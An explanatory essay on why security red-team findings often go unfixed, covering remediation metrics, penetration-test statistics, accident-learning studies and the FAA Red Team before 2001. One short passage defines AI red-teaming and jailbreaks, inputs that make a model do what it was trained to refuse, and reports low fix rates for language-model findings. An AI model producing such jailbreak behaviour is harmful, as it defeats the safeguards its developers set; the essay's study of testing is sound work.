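# Whether security red-team findings get fixed, and what decides it

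## From a red team's finding to a fix

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its defences as an adversary would, in order to find weaknesses. The practice comes from military planning. According to the Washington news station WTOP (2026), the US military helped to popularise it during the Cold War by setting "enemy" teams against its own strategies and defences. Security staff later adopted the method for computer networks, and AI developers now use it on their models.

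A red team can succeed at every attempt and report every success without making the defences any stronger, because the people who find a weakness are rarely the people who can fix it. Critics usually cite the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration's Red Team, which tested airport security before September 2001. Whether a red-team exercise makes anyone safer depends on who hears of the result, who believes it, who pays for the repair, and whether anyone checks that the repair works.

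### Red teams and their neighbours

In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team's objective as improving security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. By this definition, a red team has not met its objective if nobody acts on its results, however good its attacks were.

A penetration test is a narrower, usually contracted attempt to break into a system within set bounds, and it ends in a list of findings. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects seven definitions from different publications, three of which include the condition that testers work under specific constraints. According to one, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single weakness would. Fixing one weakness in a combination may stop the demonstrated attack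 but leave the others available for a different attack, and a different department may be responsible for each weakness.

A covert test is one that the people being tested don't know about, such as an inspector carrying a simulated bomb through a checkpoint. For computer systems, NIST's *Covert Testing* entry describes a test done without the IT staff's knowledge but with the full knowledge and permission of upper management. Secrecy matters because administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings for its duration and then change them back, according to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*.

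AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or product for harmful, insecure or unintended behaviour. A typical finding is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and the developer may not agree that the behaviour is a flaw.

Unlike these testers, an auditor compares an organisation with a list of requirements. The organisation can meet all of them and still be breached by an attacker who exploits a weakness the list doesn't cover. But an auditor has an advantage in getting problems fixed, because he can point to a rule that already binds the organisation. A red team often has no such rule and has to persuade. An accident investigator also has an advantage, because the accident has already happened. A red team reports harm that hasn't happened yet, so the organisation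 can always reply that "nobody would really do that".

### What can become of a finding

A finding is a recorded weakness, with evidence that someone can exploit it. Five things can happen to it.

The organisation can remove the weakness, which is called remediation, but this can be slow even when a patch already exists. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments of other organisations, and it reports that in one of them its team got into a federal agency through a known vulnerability in an unpatched web server. The team promptly told its contacts at the agency, but the agency took over two weeks to apply the existing patch, according to CISA's report, as quoted in ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

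Or the organisation can adopt a compensating measure, a temporary or partial safeguard that lowers the risk while the weakness remains, such as cutting a vulnerable server off from the internet until someone can rebuild it. A quick reaction to the test is neither a fix nor a compensating measure, though it can look like success. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes one assessment in which the defenders isolated all three compromised machines within 20 minutes and forced the red team off its path. When the test resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, the way identities and cloud services were configured still left routes onward.

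Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to leave the weakness unfixed. In closure without change, someone formally declares that the finding needs no further action, but the weakness is still there and nobody has taken responsibility for it. This is much worse, though the two look similar in a spreadsheet. Deadlines can encourage closure without change. *Closing investigations*, a study of how the English health system handles serious incidents, found that rigid reporting timelines can lead organisations to focus on closing investigations instead of learning from them.

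Finally, a finding may get no response. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety and reliability specialists, cites research on Swedish railways in which almost one in five recommendations from the accident investigation board led to no corrective action. Interviewees said this was mainly because some recommendations went to a body with no mandate to carry them out and others were too imprecise to act on, problems that even a correct recommendation can have.

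Leaving a finding unfixed can be the correct decision. The system may be due for retirement next month, or the repair may cost more than the harm it would prevent. A repair may also introduce a new risk (ESReDA's guide lists uncontrolled side effects among the ways that follow-up goes wrong). Severity scores alone are not enough to decide what to fix. *Remediate Penetration Test Findings*, guidance from the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), says that a flaw scoring 5 out of 10 on an internet-facing system with election data probably matters more than a 7 on an internal test system with no sensitive data. An organisation with limited staff should fix the 5 and may reasonably leave the 7 for a while.

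Such a decision is defensible if somebody with the authority to make it did so knowingly, wrote down the reasons, and set a date to review it. It can still be a mistake. In the assessment behind CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the leaders of a critical infrastructure organisation gave low priority to a vulnerability that their own security team had identified, and misjudged both how likely an attacker was to exploit it and how much damage would follow. But if the judgement is written down, the next person can at least see the reasoning and correct it.

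### Seven steps, multiplied

For a finding to end in a fix that somebody has verified, seven things have to go right:

1. The red team records it, with evidence. Automated tools produce many false alarms, and NIST's guide advises testers to validate what the tools report.
2. It reaches someone with the authority to order a change. This is less automatic than it sounds. CIS notes that organisations increasingly commission penetration tests through outside lawyers, to protect the report from disclosure, and a report under legal protection may also be harder for an engineer to obtain.
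3. That person accepts it as real. NIST lists fear of a reprimand among the reasons why staff resist tests; the same fear is a reason to dispute the results.
4. It gets an owner, an office or person responsible for fixing it.
5. The owner gets the money and staff time.
6. The owner makes the fix, preferably through the organisation's normal procedure for changes. NIST warns against hurried repairs in the middle of a test.
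7. Someone retests, repeating the attack or a variation of it. NIST counts tests that validate a fix among the assessors' duties, and warns of a conflict of interest where one person both conducts the assessment and has to address its findings.

If each of the seven steps succeeds for 90% of findings, independently of the others, only about 48% of findings end in a verified fix (0.9⁷ = 0.478).

Now let a single step drop to 30%. Perhaps findings reach the right executive but hardly any get a budget.

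| Six of the steps | The seventh | Findings that end in a verified fix |
|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 90% | 48% |
| 90% each | 30% | 16% |
| 100% each | 30% | 30% |
| 90% each | 60% | 32% |

Perfecting the six good steps would raise the overall rate to 30%, and raising the bad step to 60% would do slightly better. Because the rates multiply, an extra percentage point at the 30% step adds about 0.53 points to the total, while the same point at a 90% step adds about 0.18. Improving the weakest step is therefore the better investment, unless each point there costs more than three times as much as elsewhere. Organisations often buy a better red team, but that mostly improves the first step.

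The overall fix rate depends on the assumption that the steps fail independently. If the same tenth of findings (the trivial ones, say) would fail at every step, 90% get fixed, but if each step loses a different tenth, only 30% do. However the failures overlap, a step that passes 30% of findings limits the overall fix rate to 30%. If the red team gets one more try at each step, with the same odds, a 90% pass rate becomes 99% and a 30% pass rate becomes 51%, which brings the organisation with the bad step back to 48% overall.

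Political scientists have argued over the same kind of calculation. The Pressman–Wildavsky model of how governments carry out policy gave US federal programmes such a low probability of approval that the success of any of them looked like a paradox. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that the proof depended on its assumptions, the probabilities had no empirical basis, and the model fitted only one special case. The 90% used here has no empirical basis either. It illustrates how losses compound, and an organisation that wants to know its own losses has to measure them.

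### Where organisations lose the lessons of accidents

The nearest thing to such a measurement comes from workplace safety, where researchers have long described learning from an accident as a series of steps. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process into 11 steps in four stages: investigating the incident, planning what to do, doing it, and evaluating the result. They surveyed Dutch safety professionals and analysed 303 complete replies from seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and transport. For each step, they asked respondents whether their organisation had a formal arrangement for it and to rate how well it worked in practice on a four-point scale.

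Nearly all respondents (98%) had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluation. The share who thought their organisation performed a stage well also fell with each stage, from 65% for investigating to 60% for planning, 51% for intervening and 38% for evaluating. Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied these four figures and concluded that organisations use under 10% of their "learning potential" (the product is about 7.6%). Respondents most often named evaluation as the main bottleneck (20%), followed by reporting incidents (19%).

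Having a formal procedure for evaluation, at the end of the process, did not seem to help much. The chemical industry had one more often than any other sector (67%, against 53% overall), but its respondents rated the practice at 2.4 out of 4, and the sectors did not differ significantly on that step.

Three case studies, based on documents and interviews at large companies, suggest why. Planned actions got lost among a huge number of others from different analyses and audits, and usually nobody had an overview of them all. Every action counted as necessary, so the available time and money decided which ones were carried out. This favoured quick actions over work on underlying causes. When companies did evaluate an action, they tended to check whether someone had carried it out. The researchers found no example of a company checking whether an action was effective in preventing further incidents.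 The red-team equivalent is closing findings without retesting them. ESReDA suggests that one motive for avoiding such checks is that, in organisations not used to open evaluation, people take a bad result as criticism of the manager who approved the action.

Later work broadly agrees, though Drupsteen-Sint (2014), in *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents*, places the bottlenecks particularly in planning and evaluation. She finds that even minor problems in one step impede every later step. She identified five kinds of cause from focus groups in seven industrial and construction organisations: shortage of time, fear of negative consequences, people's beliefs about safety, lack of competence, and lack of urgency. Staff in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* described having plenty of data on what went wrong, but one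 interviewee thought that they were "not so good at" turning it into improvement. *Designing System Reforms* notes that most studies of the learning cycle examine how people investigate and analyse incidents, so there is less evidence on the later steps.

The problem of underreporting mostly doesn't carry over to deliberate tests, because workers may hide an accident, while a red team's job is to record its successes. However, the Dutch model has no step at which someone must accept that the event was real. Accidents don't need one, but a good deal can go wrong at that step with red-team findings. Evaluation differs most, because a company that changes a procedure after a rare accident may wait years to learn whether the change worked, while a red team can attack again the following week. Red teams therefore have their greatest advantage at the stage respondents rated worst, provided someone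 invites them back. They also have more reason to return, since attackers, unlike accidents, adapt to new defenses.

The figure of under 10% deserves less weight than the ranking of the stages. It comes from a survey of safety professionals in one country, with a response rate of about 30%, and Drupsteen and colleagues warn that the respondents' opinions may be somewhat biased. Multiplying the four percentages also assumes that they are independent, but respondents who rated one step highly tended to rate the others highly too (a single factor explained 70% of the variance in the performance ratings). The share who thought all four stages worked well could therefore be anything up to 38%. Even the exact share would not show how many individual findings end in a fix, because it counts respondents.

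## Counting how many findings are fixed

Counts of individual findings exist mainly because companies that sell penetration tests keep records of what they report. One such company, Cobalt in San Francisco, removes its clients' names and gives the records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition, covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, plus a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners.

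The typical organisation in this data resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but the overall resolution rate (the share of findings marked as fixed by a stated date) is 52%. Both numbers can be true, though readers need to know which findings each one counts to interpret it.

### What each percentage covers

Cyentia's summary applies the 52% to "all findings", regardless of severity. Cobalt's press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, about the same study, applies it to high-risk findings fixed within five years. In Cobalt's blog post *The State of Pentesting Report*, Wade Baker, a Cyentia co-founder who worked on the analysis, also describes a rate of about 50% for all high-risk findings combined. His account is probably right.

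The difference matters when comparing years. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) found that organisations had resolved 48% of all findings and 69% of serious ones (those that testers rated high or very high risk). The new 52% is probably neither a small improvement on the 48% nor a collapse from the 69%. Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) also gives a rate of 55% for serious findings by calendar year, and Baker writes that little had changed since the previous edition.

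The 2025 edition also used ten years of tests and the 2026 edition only five. Dropping the older years makes the result look better, because organisations used to be slower. Their median time to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. In 2025, Cobalt's *Financial Services Industry Strong at Prevention But Weak at Vulnerability Remediation* put the half-life of serious findings (the time it takes to fix half of them) at 147 days for financial firms. The 2026 figure in Cobalt's *State of Pentesting in the Software Industry* is 55 days, but financial firms are unlikely to have become nearly three times faster in a year.

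In tests of AI and language-model applications, 38% of high-risk findings are resolved, up from 21% a year earlier. Both figures appear to be pooled, so the fair comparison is with 52%, not 86%. Cobalt's technology chief blames the low rate largely on flaws inside the models, which a customer's security staff often can't fix themselves. The change of period probably affects these figures less because AI tests are recent, but owners have had an extra year to deal with the older findings.

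### The typical firm and the pool

Suppose nine firms have 10 high-risk findings each and fix 9 of them, while a tenth firm has 200 and fixes 60. The median firm fixes 90%, but together the ten firms fix 141 of 290 findings, or 49%. Cobalt's two figures differ in the same way, because each organisation counts once in the 86% and each finding counts once in the 52%.

In this example one firm holds 140 of the 149 unfixed findings. Baker looked for firms like that in the real data and found none. But the median firm's fix rate can be far above the pooled rate without one. Suppose there are 100 firms. Sixty have 10 findings each and fix 9, and the other forty have 40 each and fix 15. The median firm still fixes 90%, the pooled rate is 52%, and no firm holds more than 2.4% of the unfixed findings. This is closer to what Baker describes. Firms that resolved only some of their findings were more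 likely to have long lists, but the groups overlapped substantially, so list length alone doesn't determine which group a firm falls into.

A board that wants to compare itself with its peers needs the figures per organisation. An insurer or a government that wants to know how many known holes remain open needs the pool. Neither figure shows the spread, which is wide. In the 2025 edition, 57% of organisations resolved at least 90% of their serious findings, and 15% resolved a tenth or fewer. (It follows that the median organisation in that edition resolved at least 90%, so the 86% of 2026 is no sign of progress.)

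The same distortion can occur inside one organisation. If nine small departments fix nearly all their findings and the department with the old payment system fixes 30%, the head of security can truthfully report that the typical department fixes 90%.

### Counting the findings that are still open

The usual measure of speed is the mean or median time to resolution, which covers only closed findings. Voicu and Fouque, in *Time-to-Patch Metrics*, give an example from an outdated, non-production environment at the software company Elastic. Staff had closed 322 of the 833 vulnerabilities there, with a median time of 5 days. When Voicu and Fouque used survival analysis to include the open ones, the median was 527 days.

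Survival analysis comes from medicine and insurance, where it is used to estimate how long people live when many of them are still alive. For a finding, the "death" is the fix. An open finding is "censored", meaning the analyst knows how long it has been open but not when it will be fixed.

The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes through the days in order. Suppose a red team has reported 10 findings. The owners fix 2 of them on day 10, so 80% are still open. Another 3 are only 20 days old, so the calculation drops them after day 20 because nobody knows yet whether they will still be open on day 30. The owners fix 1 of the remaining 5 on day 30, so the estimated share still open after 30 days is four-fifths of 80%, or 64%. Averaging the time to fix would use only the 3 fixed findings and give about 17 days.

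The half-life is the age at which the share of findings still open falls to 50%. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* reports that in 2025 the median time to resolution for all findings was 67 days, while their half-life was 3.2 years. For serious findings, the median was 50 days and the half-life was 104 days. AI applications show that speed alone can be very misleading. Organisations fixed only 21% of serious AI findings, though they took only 19 days to fix those, according to SecurityCareers.help's *Beyond the Scan*, a summary of the 2025 report.

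In the 2026 data, the best 10% of organisations had a half-life of 10 days or less for high-risk findings, and the worst 10% had one of 249 days. If an organisation fixes findings at a constant rate, the share still open after *t* days is ½ raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the half-life. At that rate, the best organisations would have at most 0.2% of their high-risk findings still open after 90 days, and the worst would have 78%.

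Real findings aren't fixed at a constant rate. Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* reports that in the 2025 curve for all findings, about 85% were still open after a month, 60% after a year and 45% after five years. At the first month's pace, only about 14% would have been left after a year. Organisations fix the easy findings early, and the hard ones remain. The 0.2% is therefore almost certainly too optimistic. A firm that fixes 55% of its findings in a week and never fixes the rest also has a half-life of under 10 days. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) describes half-life as "how long vulnerabilities remain exploitable", but by definition half of them remain exploitable for longer.

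### Does continuous testing make firms fix faster?

Cobalt attributes the gap between 10 and 249 days to how organisations run their testing. It calls a programme "programmatic" if testing is continuous, integrated with software development and driven by risk, rather than ad hoc or done for compliance. Cobalt's *How to Get Top-Right of the Offensive Security Leaders Quadrant* (2026) describes the gap as "a strategic choice, not a resource constraint" and reports that programmatic organisations are 4.5 times as likely to fix critical findings within three days (45% against 10%).

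But the 45% doesn't seem to describe programmatic organisations in general. Cobalt used survey answers to sort organisations by how programmatic their testing was and how well they met their deadlines. The 45% belongs to the "Strategic Leaders", who scored high on both. Programmatic organisations with weaker deadline performance went into another group, and leaving them out makes programmatic organisations look faster than they are overall.

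Much of the remaining gap may come from differences in the deadlines organisations set. Among the Strategic Leaders, 51% had set a three-day deadline for critical findings, compared with 15% of the compliance-driven group, the source of the 10% figure. If the organisations that fixed critical findings in three days were all ones with that deadline, then 88% of the leaders with the deadline met it, as did 67% of the compliance-driven organisations with one. The ratio between the two groups would then be 1.3 instead of 4.5.

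Executives and practitioners disagreed about deadlines in the same survey, which is a reason to distrust its answers on the subject. 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners did. In Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*, 77% of practitioners and 37% of executives call deadlines a struggle. Part of this gap may arise because the two groups work at different firms. But the test records fit the practitioners' answers better, since the median organisation took 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while many aim for 7.

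Firms that choose continuous testing may also have newer software, or engineers who already release changes every day, and may fix findings quickly under any testing schedule. The Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment?* found both leaders and laggards across the whole range of high-risk shares, so the leaders didn't simply start with a milder mix of findings. That comparison doesn't show how hard each finding was to fix. Firm size matters too, whatever the strategy. In the 2025 edition, firms with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 61 days to fix serious findings, and those with 100 or fewer took 27.

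Finally, Cobalt sells continuous testing, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, though it might still be right. Sending a finding straight into the engineers' own ticketing system, with an owner attached, removes a handoff and is easy to try. But Cobalt's survey compares different organisations, so it can't separate the effect of continuous testing from other differences between the firms that use it and those that don't. A fair test would follow organisations that switched to continuous testing and compare their change in fix times with that of similar organisations that didn't switch.

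### Patching flaws that nobody disputes

Data on patching covers organisations far beyond Cobalt's customers. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. Managers don't need persuading that these are real, and the supplier has usually published a fix, so several of the steps towards fixing them are much easier than for a red team's finding. Even so, organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures come from a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon, reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

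The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records to Verizon's study. Its own account, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), puts the median time from detection to closure at 9 days, unchanged from before, compared with Verizon's 43 days. The figures probably differ because one vulnerability can sit on thousands of machines. Abbasi counts each instance separately, while Verizon's figure seems to measure the time until an organisation has patched the vulnerability everywhere, which depends on the slowest machine.

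The rate fell because organisations had far more to fix. In Abbasi's figures, the number of instances of catalogued vulnerabilities grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them than in any earlier year, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Alex Pinto, lead author on Verizon's report, told an audience that IT staff weren't slacking. "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible," he said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

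This conflicts with Cobalt's claim that resources aren't the constraint. Qualys has its own interest, since it promotes automated remediation as the answer. The two positions rest on different comparisons. Differences between firms at one time suggest that management matters, and the fall across thousands of firms at once suggests that capacity does too. An organisation can be badly run, overloaded or both, and you can't tell which from its resolution rate alone.

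A resolution rate also depends on how many findings the testers report. If a team can fix 40 findings a quarter and the red team reports 50, the rate is 80%. If the organisation then hires a better red team that reports 100, the rate drops to 40%, even though the engineers fix as many findings as before.

For *You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?* (2020), Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues interviewed 53 security practitioners and managers whose work was to find or manage vulnerabilities. They found that organisations often struggle with remediation, and that problems of trust, communication, funding and staffing hinder the search for vulnerabilities. Fifty-three interviews can't show how common each problem is, but they don't come from the testing industry's sales material. A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily solve the problems of trust and communication.

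According to SecurityCareers.help, respondents to Cobalt's 2025 survey most often cited how critical a finding was as their reason for fixing it (36%), followed by how easy it was to fix (21%). Dutch companies showed a similar preference for quick actions after accidents. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* points out that favoring quick fixes also improves the average time to resolution, even if the hard, high-risk findings stay open.

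### What to ask for

Anyone judging a programme should ask for the list of findings before any percentages. Each entry needs the red team's original severity rating, the dates it was reported and closed, its owner, and the reason for closure (a fix, a compensating measure, an accepted risk, or none). If the list also records retests, a spreadsheet is enough to calculate the measures below.

| Measure | How to game it |
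|---|---|
| Share of high-risk findings fixed within a year of the report, pooled and by department | Downgrade the hard findings, count accepted risks as fixes, or split easy findings into several |
| Share still open after 30, 90 and 365 days | Start the clock when someone assigns the finding, or close it and reopen it under a new number |
| Half-life | Fix the easy half and abandon the rest |
| Age and owner of the ten oldest high-risk findings | Accept the risk, or declare the system out of scope, just before the review |
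| Findings reported, closed and still open each quarter | Order fewer or narrower tests |
| Share of closed findings that passed a retest | Repeat only the exact attack that the owner prepared for |

Most of these tricks can be seen in the full list. Downgrading is visible if the list keeps the red team's original rating next to the current one, and a rush of accepted risks is visible in the reasons for closure. The choice of date is harder to spot. When Voicu and Fouque moved their snapshot at Elastic to just before the monthly round of patches, the median age of vulnerabilities, including open ones, fell from about 33 days to about 19, though the process hadn't changed. A judge should therefore choose the date and not announce it far ahead.

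The easiest way to raise a resolution rate is to find fewer problems. This is also the hardest trick to detect, because problems the red team never found don't appear in the list of findings. The managers who gain most from it may also set the red team's scope and budget.

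## Connecting the red team to people who can order a fix

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated US airline security until 2001, ran a red team for about eleven years. Its agents repeatedly got simulated bombs past airport security and sent headquarters a report on every trip, but many of the weaknesses they reported remained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. About a month later, one of the team's leaders accused his managers of suppressing its findings. Official inquiries into his complaint traced where the findings went. Much of what went wrong began with the team's charter, which set out its mandate.

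### Easy bags and cluttered bags

After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the head of the FAA promised a presidential commission and two congressional committees that the agency would improve airline security. The FAA set up the Red Team in 1990 to keep that promise, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers. The team had 4 to 8 agents at a time. They belonged to a headquarters staff in the FAA's security division, and that staff was also supposed to turn their findings into better security measures.

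Airlines used contractors to screen passengers and bags, and FAA field offices inspected the screening. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), the department's internal watchdog, reported that field inspectors had to put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that the X-ray operator could readily see it. The FAA's Red Team disguised its device in a cluttered bag, as a terrorist might.

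Bogdan Dzakovic, a Red Team leader from 1995, later testified to the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks. According to his *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), where a field office reported that screeners at an airport found 90% of test objects, screeners found about 10% in the Red Team's 1998 tests, and about 3% at one airport. The security division itself had ordered these tests to check whether the field offices' results were valid.

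The Inspector General confirmed that the team found high failure rates throughout its existence, but his report omitted sensitive security information and gave almost no figures. The percentages therefore come mostly from Dzakovic and from press reports. The Village Voice, for example, reported 446 successful breaches in 450 attempts at San Francisco by 1998.

### Where a finding went

After each trip the team sent a written report to the security division's headquarters. Staff there sent a summary to the field offices, which could act on it as they saw fit. Headquarters also sent letters of correction telling the airlines what to fix, and the airlines replied to headquarters. The Inspector General found that the field offices typically saw neither the letters nor the replies. An inspector at the airport might know roughly what the Red Team had found there, but not what the airline had promised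 to do about it, so he could not check whether it had kept the promise.

Nobody at headquarters tracked whether the airlines fixed anything. Nobody routinely told the Red Team what happened to its findings, and some members came to believe management had done nothing. A senior official began improving feedback to the team in early 2001, a few months before its work ended.

The team's only governing document was a "Concept of Operations" that its manager, Leo Boivin, issued in 1994. He did not specify which tests the team should run, how it should choose airports, what its reports should contain, who should receive them, or who was responsible for following up on them. The field offices, rather than the team, were generally responsible for retesting.

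But a field office that used an easy bag could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding a hidden bomb. Suppose the screeners at an airport find 10% of hidden devices and 90% of easy ones, as in Dzakovic's account. If the Red Team sends through one bag with a hidden device and a field inspector later sends an easy one, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the airport fails the first test and passes the second, even though nothing has changed.

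The team was close to the top of the agency. Boivin reported to the head of the security division, Admiral Cathal Flynn, who reported to the FAA's Administrator. In 1998 Dzakovic sent the Administrator a memo through his managers, and says he never got an answer. He then went to the Inspector General's office, several congressional offices and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. He says the auditors were very concerned but told him they had no authority to act.

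Many people had heard of the problem. But the screeners worked for the airlines' contractors, and the FAA could make an airline improve only by enforcing its rules, with fines if necessary.

### Too realistic to enforce

The FAA could not use the Red Team's results to impose fines. To be legally enforceable, a test had to follow standard criteria that the screening contractors knew about. The Red Team used clutter and disguise to make its tests informative. The FAA told the Inspector General that the team's methods went beyond the standard criteria, so it didn't consider the findings suitable for enforcement proceedings.

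The rule was sensible because an inspector with enough time can pack a bag that no screener would catch, and a contractor could fairly object to a fine for missing it. But the rule also meant that an airline could avoid penalties by training its screeners to spot the standard object in a tidy bag.

Fines were a weak threat anyway. Micah Zenko, who studied the FAA team for his book *Red Team: How to Succeed by Thinking Like the Enemy* (2015), said at the book's launch that arbitration reduced the fines to almost nothing.

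Sometimes a covert test could still lead to official action. In April 1998, a Red Team agent checked a bag in Miami, got off the plane in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and didn't reboard, to see whether the airline would remove her luggage. The team reported the test to the local FAA office, which investigated and found that the bag had never left Miami. It also found that the airline hadn't followed the required manual procedure for matching bags to passengers, and the FAA sent the airline a letter of correction for that.

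This works only if a rule covers the weakness. When none did, the FAA had to change its rules, which it did slowly. At a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), staff investigators called the agency's rule-making cumbersome and linked this to its conflicting duties to regulate and promote the industry. Congress had directed the FAA in 1996 to certify screening companies, but the agency still hadn't finished the rule in September 2001. Flynn objected at the hearing that his division did far more than write rules.

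### Thirty-one suitcases at Frankfurt

In 1996 the Red Team planned to send 60 test suitcases through US airlines' checked-baggage X-ray screening at Frankfurt. Screeners missed the simulated bomb in each of the first 13. The FAA suspended the tests to give the airlines a chance to improve. When the team resumed a few months later, the screeners missed another 18, and Flynn ended the project.

Continuing the tests would have added little information about how bad the screening was. If screeners had been finding even one bomb in ten, they would have missed 31 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³¹ = 0.038). But the last 18 suitcases also tested whether the airlines had improved after being given months to do so, and there was no sign that they had. By stopping early, the FAA gave up the chance to find out whether the next attempt at a fix worked any better.

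Dzakovic says the FAA never again let the team test this way at a foreign airport. The Inspector General's office gave the Special Counsel a different account. The FAA had expected poor results because X-ray machines at the time produced bad black-and-white images. It had ordered the tests to get data that would help persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detectors, which airports later received. The FAA's regional manager and his inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with X-ray pictures of the suitcases that had contained the devices. He also took the results to the German transport ministry, and Germany agreed to add more layers of security, but nobody told the Red Team about any of this.

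If this account is right, Dzakovic was wrong to say that nothing happened, but that doesn't show the measures worked. The Inspector General's office said only that Germany was reputed to have highly refined security, which is much weaker evidence than a test. Dzakovic blamed the failures on inattentive operators instead of poor machines, and he reported equally bad results in 2000 and 2001 at another European airport that had the latest equipment. A retest at Frankfurt after the training, but before any new machines arrived, would have helped show whether the operators or the machines were to blame.

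### Suppression or neglect

In his disclosure, Dzakovic complained about poor follow-up and also alleged that Flynn and Boivin suppressed bad results and kept the team away from airports that had done especially badly, to protect the airlines. Both men denied it. The Inspector General found no evidence of deliberate suppression, but he found considerable merit in Dzakovic's concerns about reporting and corrective action.

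The evidence on San Juan was mixed. Dzakovic said that an airline manager there had remarked, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security," and that Boivin had told him to stop testing and leave the remark out of his report. The agent who had supposedly heard the remark didn't recall it, and Boivin didn't recall the mission. The remark isn't in the team's report.

The claim that managers kept the team away from San Juan is hard to settle. The team went back in each of the next three years, which seems to count against the claim, but Dzakovic said that on those visits it ran different tests and didn't check whether earlier failures had been fixed. The Inspector General's office found a note showing that one return trip was meant as a follow-up. It didn't look into the purpose of the others, because it had already concluded that follow-up wasn't part of the team's mission. The charter didn't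 require retests, so a manager who wanted to avoid a second bad result didn't need to forbid one.

Dzakovic called the investigation superficial and complained that the Inspector General's staff had not interviewed many of his witnesses. He also pointed out that the same office had failed to act when he approached it before the attacks. The staff replied that they had considered all the relevant documents, and they interviewed him again in March 2003. They also examined the team's statistics and found no pattern of dropping a type of test after bad results.

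The Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, accepted the Inspector General's findings as reasonable. But where he had written of "programmatic weaknesses", she told the President that the programme was "grossly mismanaged" and that this had created a substantial and specific danger to public safety. She thought security suffered equally whether the managers had suppressed the red team's findings or neglected them.

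When asked about accountability, the Transportation Security Administration, the new agency that had taken over airport security, replied that it had kept all former Red Team members out of its own covert testing. Kaplan did not accept this answer. She pointed out that the Inspector General had found fault only with the managers above the team, not with its members. The agency had not told her what it had done about those managers, so the only consequences it reported were for the people who had found the weaknesses. Dzakovic says that his main job in 2002 was punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees. The agency said that his next post used his skills. When Kaplan wrote, her office was still investigating his complaint of retaliation.

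Dzakovic claimed too much when he said in *The Paul Revere Forum*, an earlier public statement, that the 9/11 attacks "could and should have been completely avoided". The 9/11 Commission's staff thought that several of the hijackers had probably carried short knives that the rules allowed on board. A screener who found one would have handed it back. Better detection of guns and bombs, which the Red Team mostly tested, might have made no difference that day. Zenko also concedes that acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks.

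### Two accounts of advance notice

The 1994 charter required unannounced tests. In an August 1999 email, Boivin told the team to contact the FAA's own security managers at airports before testing CTX machines, which scan baggage for explosives. He told the Inspector General that this saved money, because agents often arrived to find the machine out of service or no trained operator on duty. The agents were supposed to ask only whether a machine and an operator were available, without giving the date or time of the test. Several team members supported his account.

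Dzakovic says he was instructed to warn the local office a couple of days ahead because the results had been so poor. On his next two missions, he says, the airports detected everything. When he stopped giving notice, the results fell back to their usual level.

The Inspector General compared CTX tests before and after the change and found that failures were slightly more common afterwards. His office also noted that Dzakovic had been on missions with perfect detection before August 1999.

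Two missions are too few to prove that notice made the difference. The Inspector General's comparison is not much better, because it assumes that agents obeyed the instruction, and his office acknowledged that they did so inconsistently. If notice raised detection from 40% to 80%, but agents gave it for only a quarter of the later tests, the overall rate would rise only to 50%. Harder test objects could easily cancel out that gain, and Dzakovic says the team did switch to harder objects in that period. Settling the question would have required a record of which tests the agents had announced.

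The Inspector General's office agreed that advance notice broke the charter, but said Boivin had written the charter and was entitled to change it. A rule against warning the people being tested gives little protection if the team's manager can suspend it by email.

### What to write into a charter

Zenko's book, the usual source of advice, sets out six principles, according to James King's review in *Small Wars Journal*. The boss must support the team. The team should be as objective as an outsider but know the organisation like an insider. Its members should be fearless sceptics with some tact, and they need to know many methods. The organisation must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. It should also use red teams just enough, since too much testing would stop it getting anything else done.

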